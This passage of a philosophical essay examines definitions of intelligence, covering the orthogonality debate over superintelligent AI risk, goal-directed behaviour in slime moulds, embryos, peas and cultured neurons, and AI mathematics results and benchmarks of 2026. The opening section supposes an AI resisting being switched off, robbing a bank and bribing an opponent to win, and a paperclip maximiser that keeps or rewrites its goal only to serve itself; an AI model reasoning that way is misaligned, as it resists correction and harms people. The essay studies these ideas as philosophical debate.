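1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Combining them would be like arguing that feathers are light, that nothing light is dark, and so that no feathers are dark. In the first premise, the word means general intelligence of the sort people have, but far more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Since people can reflect on their goals and change them, something that greatly exceeded people in nearly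 every way should be able to do so too.

Müller and Cannon then ask whether one sense of intelligence would serve for both premises. Suppose we choose the instrumental sense. Programs that play Go better than any person already exist, and they threaten nobody, because they consider nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. That means stepping outside the problem it started with. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that can take the general's view of its situation should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find no good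 reason why its thinking would stop just short of that.

They consider two ways of rescuing the argument. One could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to find out, or that the machine might see what is right and not be motivated to do it. Each adds a large philosophical assumption that people who warn about AI had not defended. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound version of the argument, though they allow that they may be wrong and that badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage.

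If Müller and Cannon are right, the goal definition captures only instrumental intelligence and leaves out something that general intelligence includes. But if we use Tegmark's glossary throughout, "intelligence" doesn't change meaning. His general intelligence differs from narrow intelligence only in breadth, and superintelligence is general intelligence far above the human level, so all three are instrumental. Müller and Cannon can answer that such broad intelligence would include the ability to examine goals. That seems right, so what matters is what the machine would do after examining its goals.

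### How a paperclip maximiser would think about its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he doubts that it would often change them. A machine whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, for example, might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Since its final goal is still to maximise paperclips, it would judge each goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and so would usually keep the goal it has.

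A machine can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips, captured by a more powerful machine that can read its code. If the prisoner refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The prisoner rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

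All of this reasoning serves the original goal, so Häggström says it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample. He also does not accept that certain moral thoughts are out of the machine's reach. It can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means the number of games won, the statement is false, and a highly intelligent machine will reject it just as it rejects the statement that the moon is made of green cheese. If the statement is about human suffering, the machine can agree that it is true without caring.

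The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine with the final goal of making paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström first answered that this would contradict the description of the case, because a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier would only ever have had the goal of making them until something worthier came along. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that intelligent machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he was defending.

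Tegmark doubts that assumption too, even though he likes the orthogonality thesis. People's goals change a good deal as they learn, and few adults care about the programmes they loved as toddlers. He imagines programming a machine to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. As it learns more about the world, it discovers that there are no souls. The paperclip machine could compare two futures by counting paperclips, but this machine has nothing to count, so the argument for keeping its goal no longer works. It will have to do something else, which need not be good.

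Like Häggström, Müller and Cannon face this difficulty. They are right that people reflect on their goals and change them, but people also reflect and stay cruel, or become worse. A superintelligent machine that could revise its goals would be safe only if the revisions led to goals we would welcome. Müller and Cannon themselves say that there are arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them.

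According to Häggström, reflection would make every sufficiently intelligent machine moral only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical about it but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he grants that most of his argument would fail if it were true. Since it might be false, he thinks the risk remains.

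Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a position between these extremes. If a machine's goal changes as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis suggests that the machine could end up with almost any goal, and the Tall Order suggests that it always ends up with the same one. It might instead end up with one of a limited number of goals, depending on the goal it started with.

The dispute over the goal definition is about what "choosing goals well" means. Part of choosing well is instrumental. People achieve less when their goals conflict, and someone who doesn't know what they want may find out by thinking about it. A measure of success at goals already covers both. It doesn't cover the choice between a worthless goal and a worthwhile one when an agent could pursue either equally well. If there are moral truths that any good enough thinker would discover, failing to see them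 is a failure of intelligence that the definition misses. If there are no such truths, we can still condemn or fight the paperclip maximiser, but we have no grounds for calling it stupid.

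## Experiments on slime moulds, plants and cultured neurons

The goal definition doesn't require a brain, and biologists have reported goal-directed behaviour in slime moulds, embryos, pea seedlings and neurons in a dish. To judge these reports, we need a way to tell whether something has a goal without relying on how purposeful it looks.

### Romeo and the iron filings

The psychologist William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it. Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it, while the filings have a fixed path that may or may not lead to the magnet. James concluded that pursuing ends and choosing the means to them are the mark of mind.

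Physiologists of his time were already using this idea in experiments. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wiped the acid off. A simple trigger connected only to the right leg could have caused this, so they amputated the foot. Often the frog then used its left foot, which such a trigger could not explain.

Tegmark's notion of a goal depends partly on who is explaining the behaviour. James's criterion suggests an experiment that any observer can repeat, which is to block a system's usual route and see whether it reaches the same end by another. The more obstacles the system gets past, the more of its behaviour a single goal explains, whereas each obstacle needs a new causal explanation.

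A single detour is weak evidence, because a dammed river also finds a new channel, though it never flows uphill to do so. In another of James's examples, someone turns a jar of water upside down over a frog. Air bubbles would stay trapped at the top, but the frog swims down, round the rim and up to the surface. The frog has to move away from the air to reach it, which a simple upward pull can't explain.

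Passing the test doesn't show that a system is conscious. James reports that some writers saw how well reflexes suit their ends and inferred that feeling must guide the reflexes. Others inferred that even voluntary actions don't need feeling.

### A slime mould in a maze and in a trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It is large enough to see and crawls about as a network of tubes. Nakagaki and colleagues showed in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000) that it can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. They let it spread through the whole maze and then put food at the entrance and the exit. According to a press release from Nakagaki's institute, RIKEN (*粘菌が迷路を最短ルートで解く能力があることを世界で初めて発見*, 2000), the slime mould first withdrew from the dead ends, leaving tubes along every route that joined the food. It then kept one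 thick tube along the shortest route, which let it feed in both places while remaining one individual.

The slime mould already filled every corridor of the maze when the food arrived, so this is less like Romeo's detour than it sounds. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) compares it to giving a robot a complete map. The maze studies don't show learning either. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, researchers have never made the same slime mould solve the same maze twice.

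Reid and colleagues set a task much closer to James's. They put a U-shaped piece of plastic on a dish of jelly, between a slime mould and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the jelly under the plastic and drew the slime mould into the U, but the slime mould could not cross the dry plastic. Anything that only moved towards the sugar would have stayed there, like the filings behind their card.

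A slime mould leaves a trail of slime as it crawls. When Reid and colleagues offered slime moulds a choice between a clean path and one with slime on it, 39 out of 40 took the clean path. When both paths had slime, they showed no preference. In the trap, 23 out of 24 slime moulds on clean jelly reached the sugar within 120 hours. On jelly already coated with slime, where they could not distinguish their own trails, only 8 out of 24 did. Without the trap, all but one in each group reached the sugar, so the coating had not stopped them from sensing it.

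On clean jelly, the slime mould passes James's test because it leaves a dead end and reaches the sugar another way. But Reid and colleagues found a short rule that explains how it does this. The slime mould moves towards sugar and avoids slime unless there is slime everywhere. This rule also explains its failures on coated jelly, whereas saying that it has the goal of reaching sugar does not.

It is unclear whether the slime mould has a goal by Tegmark's criterion, because which explanation is easier depends on how much detail we want. The rule explains the behaviour at least as well as the goal does. But the goal is much simpler than a full causal account, which would have to follow the pulsing parts of the cell that push its contents towards food.

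A simple process can produce an impressive result. In 2010, Nakagaki's team put oats on a dish to represent the towns around Tokyo. According to *Model organism as boundary object*, the slime mould recreated the railway network between them fairly precisely. The team then made a mathematical model that produced similar networks. Designing a railway is a complex goal for people, but that doesn't show the slime mould did anything like what the engineers did.

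### Levin's embryos

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, also defines intelligence as competence in goal-directed problem-solving. In the recorded conversation *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, he and Perez apply this definition to cells, animals and machines. Levin thinks people notice intelligence mainly in medium-sized things that move through space, such as crows and octopuses. If we could sense our own blood chemistry as vividly as we see, he says, we would recognise the liver and kidneys as intelligent, because they keep that chemistry within limits under all sorts of stress.

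His clearest example is a frog embryo whose mouth an experimenter has moved to one side. The mouth returns to its proper place as the tadpole develops. Normal development never begins with the mouth out of place, so the cells must reach the usual result by a different route, as James's test requires.

Levin gives no figures in the conversation for how often this works. A 2025 paper, *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, reports that earlier studies found a robust ability to correct such faces, but it examines defects that persist. According to the paper, those studies also left unclear how a tadpole detects that something is out of place. We cannot tell which defects the cells can repair just from knowing that their goal is to build a normal face.

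Levin's laboratory produced a lasting line of two-headed flatworms with normal genes by altering electrical signals among the worms' cells. If the cells work towards a stored body plan, as Levin believes, we would expect a change to that plan to have this effect even when the genes stay the same.

Levin's essay *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes a treatment that makes a frog regrow a leg. The treatment lasts only 24 hours, but the leg grows for a year and a half. Levin interprets this as persuading the cells to commit to a long journey. However, a brief trigger can also start a long process that has no goal, as when pushing over one domino topples a whole row. To show that the cells have a goal in James's sense, researchers would have to disturb the growing leg and see whether it still formed correctly.

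As a student, Levin scratched early duck embryos, each a disk of perhaps 50,000 cells, so that they separated into two or three islands. Each island became a separate embryo, though the same cells would otherwise have built one duck. The goal definition assumes that we know which system we are judging, but we can't always identify the thing that has a goal before we see what the cells do.

Levin rates today's machines low on agency. He says the parts of a robot are fairly dumb and any intelligence belongs to the whole, while an animal's cells, tissues and organs all solve problems of their own. Organisms also have to find energy and work out where their bodies end. But he sees no fundamental divide between organisms and machines, and expects that engineers could build machines with these features.

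### The objection that it is only chemistry

Critics can object that Levin is redescribing chemistry as problem-solving, and can use the slime mould as a good example. Nakagaki and Yamada, in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, suggest that the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which waves spread through a mixture of non-living chemicals, may also be able to find a way through a maze. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) proposes that a simple mechanism of interacting rhythms in the cell could explain the slime mould's success. If a chemical mixture can solve a maze, either the mixture has a little intelligence or solving a maze doesn't require any.

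Levin replies that each of us was once a single cell, a "little blob of chemistry and physics", and that physics never suddenly turned into mind. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that the cell already had a small amount of intelligence, because a trait can be absent at first and still develop gradually, as a beard does.

Levin's better reply is that brains also work by chemistry, so if "it is only chemistry" ruled out intelligence, it would rule out ours. We should judge the description of a goal by whether it helps us predict or change what a system does. He thinks it does, because it led his laboratory to look for signals that change the body plan instead of trying to direct every cell.

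This is a defence of goals as a research tool, but it also exposes a weakness in Tegmark's criterion. Saying that a tadpole's cells are building a normal face is currently much easier than explaining how they do it. If biologists found a short chemical explanation, the criterion might imply that the cells no longer had a goal, though the tadpole would not have changed.

### Pea seedlings and a fan

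James listed the growth of plants among the useful processes that most people attribute to "automatic mechanism". Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, claimed that peas can also learn by association. The researchers tried to teach seedlings that moving air predicts light, much as Pavlov taught dogs that a sound predicts food.

Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew for an hour before a blue light came on. The light changed sides between sessions. The fan was always on the same side as the light for some plants and on the opposite side for others. Then 26 plants got the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the most recent light. The other 19 got neither fan nor light.

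All 19 controls grew towards the most recent light. Of the 26 test plants, 17 grew into the arm where the fan's position predicted light, including 8 of the 13 trained with light on the fan's side and 9 of the 13 trained with light on the opposite side. If the fan had only disturbed the plants and made them grow into either arm at random, 17 or more would still have grown into the predicted arm about one time in twelve. The strongest evidence for learning was the contrast with the controls, but a disturbance would explain that equally well. A second experiment again found that most plants grew into the predicted arm, but only if they were trained during their daytime.

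Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the study with 203 plants in the main groups. This was after excluding about 40 per cent of all the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. An observer who did not know each plant's treatment recorded the results. The fan made no significant difference, but the control plants only slightly favoured the side of the last light.

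The original team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) that this made the test unsuitable, because Pavlov's experiment would not have worked with dogs that didn't salivate at food. They also suggested that light had leaked between Markel's closely spaced tubes. Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that nearly all the light reaching each plant came from inside its own tube. Markel thought the surprising result was in the original study, where every control plant had followed a single hour of light after earlier light from the other side.

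In *Associative learning in plants*, Cvrčková (2021) offers another explanation: the two groups of seedlings had grown under different kinds of lamp before the experiments. But if the effect is so easy to lose, Cvrčková adds, it may not matter much to plants in nature. Researchers at the University of Murcia argue that the experiments can neither confirm nor rule out learning, because the opaque tubes hide the plants as they grow. They have planned a replication with time-lapse photography. In November 2026, the entry for *Learning by Association in Plants* in FORRT's replication database listed only Markel's attempt, which it recorded as a failure. So there is no good evidence yet that peas learn by association, though they might.

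The dispute over whether peas can learn matters less under the goal definition than under Chollet's. A seedling that bends towards light has some ability to reach light whether or not it learns, so it has a little intelligence under the goal definition if getting light counts as one of its goals. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the result of the dispute could decide whether a pea has any.

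### Neurons that played Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected layers of living neurons to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). The neurons came from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in some areas of the dish moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

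The team could not reward the neurons with food or points, so they relied on a theory that living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable. The cells received a brief, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. If the theory was right, the cells would change their activity in ways that led to fewer misses.

The researchers analysed 399 sessions. Twenty cultures played the full game across 239 of these, and the other 160 were controls. In some controls the dish contained no cells, in others a culture moved the paddle without receiving any signal about the ball, and in others random noise moved the paddle. The team compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes with the average in the next fifteen. Only the cultures playing the full game improved, and by the end they did better than every control group.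 Part of the human cells' improvement came from starting below most of the controls.

A second experiment tested whether feedback mattered. Cultures that received a regular pulse after a hit and random stimulation after a miss improved during a session. Cultures that received silence after a miss did not improve, nor did those for which the game simply continued. This is good evidence that what happened after a miss affected how the cells behaved.

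The experiment is not quite James's test, because nobody blocked a successful method to see whether the cells would find another. The team could have done this by swapping the "up" and "down" areas mid-game and measuring how well the cells' play recovered. But the cells had no built-in connection between the signals and the paddle, so they had to acquire whatever skill they had. DeepMind's *Breakout* program also had to acquire its skill, though it became far better at its game.

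The title's claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience" caused most of the controversy. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use the word to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment did not measure. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 co-authors (2023) describe a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, one expert called the results interesting and important but "simple" circuit responses.

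A stipulated meaning is legitimate if readers keep it in mind, but this definition makes sentience very common. The *Breakout* program also responds to its input and adapts, so it would also count as sentient. The experiment doesn't show that the neurons are sentient in the sense of having feelings.

Some critics also doubted that the neurons were playing Pong. A blog post from The NESS (2022) calls the game "essentially just a metaphor", since the researchers could have displayed the same signals in hundreds of other ways. That is true, but a chess program also plays without any information about physical pieces. Under the goal definition, the cells have a little ability to keep the ball in play, however the game is displayed. It is less clear whether returning the ball was their goal. If the team's theory is right, the cells were seeking predictable input, and hitting the ball was a way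 to get it.

### Which living things count

These experiments support applying the goal definition beyond brains, but mostly to systems with a small amount of intelligence. The slime mould and the cultured neurons have measurable abilities, and embryos can correct large disturbances. None of them approaches the breadth of abilities that Tegmark calls general intelligence. Some of their goals may not be complex, or may not be goals at all.

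A biology-only definition excludes every machine, but its supporters still have to decide which living things are intelligent. If being alive is enough, a pea seedling is intelligent even if it learns nothing, and "intelligent" means little more than "alive". If intelligence requires neurons, the Pong cultures may qualify, but slime moulds don't. Supporters then have to explain what neurons contribute, since a slime mould can escape from a trap without them.

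Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, takes a more careful approach. A living thing has cognition, in a minimal and unconscious sense, only if it does all of the following:

- It combines several signals in a way that depends on the context.
- It chooses flexibly among possible responses.
- It uses information from beyond the immediate stimulus.
- It adjusts as a whole organism in ways that a simple stimulus and response can't describe.

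Rosciglione concludes that plants aren't intelligent in the strong sense of solving problems consciously or deliberately. The criteria exclude simple reflexes but don't require a brain, and apart from the word "organism", nothing in them obviously excludes a machine.

Reid and colleagues took the idea for their slime mould experiment from robotics. Simple robots also get stuck in U-shaped obstacles, and engineers solved this by giving the robots a memory of where they had been. If a slime mould shows a little intelligence by escaping, a supporter of the biology-only definition has to explain why a robot that escapes in much the same way shows none. Self-maintenance may explain why the slime mould has a goal of its own, but not how it finds the way out.

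## What the performance of AI systems shows

The machines Tegmark described in 2017 beat people only at narrow tasks such as chess and Atari games. AI systems now make discoveries that need something more inventive, such as the insight behind a mathematical discovery. Supporters of a biology-only definition could accept the earlier results and say that intelligence needs this inventiveness, but that requirement would not exclude current systems.

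### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had answered a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The question, known as the unit distance problem, is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and the model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians improved on it within weeks.

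On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 370 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose we want to divide the guests at a party between two rooms so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are separated. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One fast method always separates at least 87.8 per cent of the greatest possible number of pairs. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard.

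The next famous conjecture to be settled, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerns the 3-SAT problem, in which we have a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" and want to know whether any choice of true and false meets them all. With n letters there are 2^n choices, or about 10^30 for a hundred letters. The hypothesis was that every method takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

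An invented example of such an exponent, √n, shows how much that can matter. Going from 100 letters to 400 would raise the number of steps from 2^10, about a thousand, to 2^20, about a million. Trying every choice would go from 10^30 steps to 10^120. Anthropic's method also counts the choices that meet the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal research version of the company's model Claude discovered the result.

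On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. In its simplest version, the hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. According to the hypothesis, this difference never gets much larger than the square root of the number we count up to, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and gave up looking for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

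Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP and says researchers had regarded it as a warm-up to that question since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas look almost the same. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

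OpenAI settled how fast two square tables of numbers can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and researchers had been lowering the exponent ever since. OpenAI's system reached 9/4 in October, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means roughly 10^9 steps instead of 10^12, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

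This is a problem for the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for programs that only recombine text they have seen. Such a program, trained on what the experts wrote, would have answered 2.

### Whose achievement it was

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, accepts the result and calls it amazing, but objects to saying that AI solved the problem alone. Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who guided Claude for months. Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it without him, and argues that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, the process would not have needed a human guide.

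He is right about the credit. The goal definition applies to whatever accomplished the goal, which here was Alpöge and Claude together. We can't tell from the proof how far Claude would have got alone, just as we can't tell from a doubles win in tennis how good either player is at singles.

To judge a machine's own ability, we have to look at results with less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release, where most of the results came from a single prompt. People still chose the problems and built the system, but someone who only types in a question has not supplied the answer. Most of the ability shown in October therefore belonged to the machine.

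Marcus's inference about general intelligence is weaker. Mathematicians rely on collaborators too, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. To show that Claude lacks it, Marcus would need to say what kind of help Alpöge gave and why a generally intelligent system could have managed without it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) gives an example of ordinary supervision. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't rely on their agreement alone. The need for this checking is a limitation of the models he uses, though he would presumably want someone to check a colleague's proof as well.

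### Proofs that nobody has understood

Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

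A proof checker could approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean, because whoever translates the theorem into code may do it badly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both problems. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

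So the proof is correct, but no mathematician can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The October results were in much the same state when they appeared. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. He quotes her complaint that the paper is too "horribly written" for anyone to read without help from AI. Its central construction, a recursive code completely new to her, struck her as "alien craziness". The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

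In September, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, the main goal of mathematics. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solved problem will no longer be a sign that anybody understands more.

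Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though it took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. The comparison supports him only partly, because each part of the classification had at least an author who understood it.

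The medallists' declaration is about what *people* understand, not whether Claude understands its own proof, so it isn't evidence that AI systems don't understand mathematics. If understanding consists of abilities, as one answer to the Chinese Room has it, there is some evidence that the machines do understand. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what a key component of the Unique Games proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered all over the paper. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the whole proof and got one. When a student can explain an argument again in a better order, we normally take that as a sign that they have understood it, though Searle would not accept this evidence for machines.

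The goal definition can accommodate the medallists' complaint, because proving a theorem and making it intelligible to other mathematicians are separate goals. The systems of 2026 are extremely good at the first and, judging by the October papers, were rather poor at the second unless someone asked them to try again. A person who is brilliant at proofs is still intelligent even if they can't explain them well.

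### What a biology-only definition can survive

The results refute two claims used to support biology-only definitions of intelligence, namely that machines can't make deep discoveries and that they can only give back what people have put in. The results also count against Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical progress needs a kind of insight that no algorithm has.

A definition is harder to refute than a prediction. Someone who defines intelligence as a capacity of living things can accept every theorem a machine proves and still refuse to call the machine intelligent, because the definition doesn't depend on achievements. If intelligence has a hidden nature, as water does, performance is only a symptom of it, and the same symptom can have two causes. Horses use muscles to pull carts, but a tractor's ability to pull a cart doesn't show that it has muscles.

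Keeping the definition in this way makes the word less useful, however. We usually call people intelligent partly to say what they will be able to do. If the word applies only to living things, then we learn nothing about whether a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis, run a company or outwit us in a negotiation by hearing that it isn't intelligent. We would need a second word for whatever lets both people and machines do these things, and we would use it for most of the purposes that "intelligence" serves now. By Carnap's standards for an explication, this loss of usefulness counts against the biology-only definition. So does the loss of a central example, since until this year anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as intelligent for that alone.

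Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who say they will take notice when AI does some particular thing and then, once it has, name another. The complaint is fair against people who keep changing the achievement they require, but it doesn't apply to Jaeger, who said in 2023 that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals. The results of 2026 have little bearing on whether AI meets that condition, since people told the machines which problems to work on.

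Anyone who dismisses a machine's successes on the grounds that performance is irrelevant to intelligence can't cite its blunders as evidence that it lacks intelligence.

### Every test contains a definition

We can't judge how intelligent a system is from a list of theorems. We need a test, and its designer has to decide what earns points. A chess tournament measures skill, regardless of how the player acquired it. An IQ test gives points for quick answers to questions that people of the same age find moderately hard. A machine can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without either test being faulty.

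Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns, then designed the ARC puzzles to test for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling in every enclosed area or completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. The puzzles assume only very basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each one has its own rule, so stored answers should be of little use.

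In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on these puzzles within the spending limit set by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent. The second run was better by the goal definition, but it is of little use for comparing systems at equal resources, because the 12 extra points took so much more computing. The percentage alone doesn't show this, so the Foundation now publishes the cost per puzzle next to it.

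The Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, after checking that at least two people had solved each puzzle in no more than two attempts. The leading models scored below 10 per cent at first. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number a person needs. People could finish all the games. The leading models scored below 1 per cent that month, but much stronger models have come out since.

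Two months later, an unreleased OpenAI model found its counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. In the spring of 2026, then, an ordinary person was far better than the best released models at learning an unfamiliar game, but far worse than the OpenAI model at geometry. Someone who thinks of intelligence as efficient learning will care most about the games. If the OpenAI model was as bad at the games as the released ones, Tegmark's rule for comparing programs doesn't rank either the person or the model above the other.

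*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper Tegmark co-authored, uses a different standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten components worth ten points each.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
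| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On this measure, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, before any AI system had solved a famous open problem. The scale stops at what an educated adult can do, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to a system's score. This is reasonable for a test of whether a machine has reached the human level in every area. But Tegmark's original definition of intelligence, the ability to accomplish complex goals, has no ceiling and doesn't mention people. As a measure of intelligence in that sense, the scale leaves out the most striking thing that machines have done.

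Measuring machines against human abilities also affects which gaps we notice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it didn't retain what it learned in one session for use in later ones. That is a serious lack by any standard, and Tegmark's glossary includes learning in general intelligence. But a list of abilities that started from machines might include holding a whole library in mind while answering a question. Every human would do badly on that, yet nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. If we then conclude from the human list that a machine lacks it, we need a reason for starting from people. Wanting to know which human jobs a machine could take over is a good reason. Without such a purpose, the choice begins to look like chauvinism in Block's sense, even though it has nothing to do with carbon.

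### Capability and intelligence

In February 2026, before any of the year's famous proofs, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They point out that general intelligence can't require perfection or skill at everything, since no human has either. It also can't require being like a human, since we wouldn't demand that of aliens. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines on the same kind of evidence. In one Turing test in 2025, for example, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual person.

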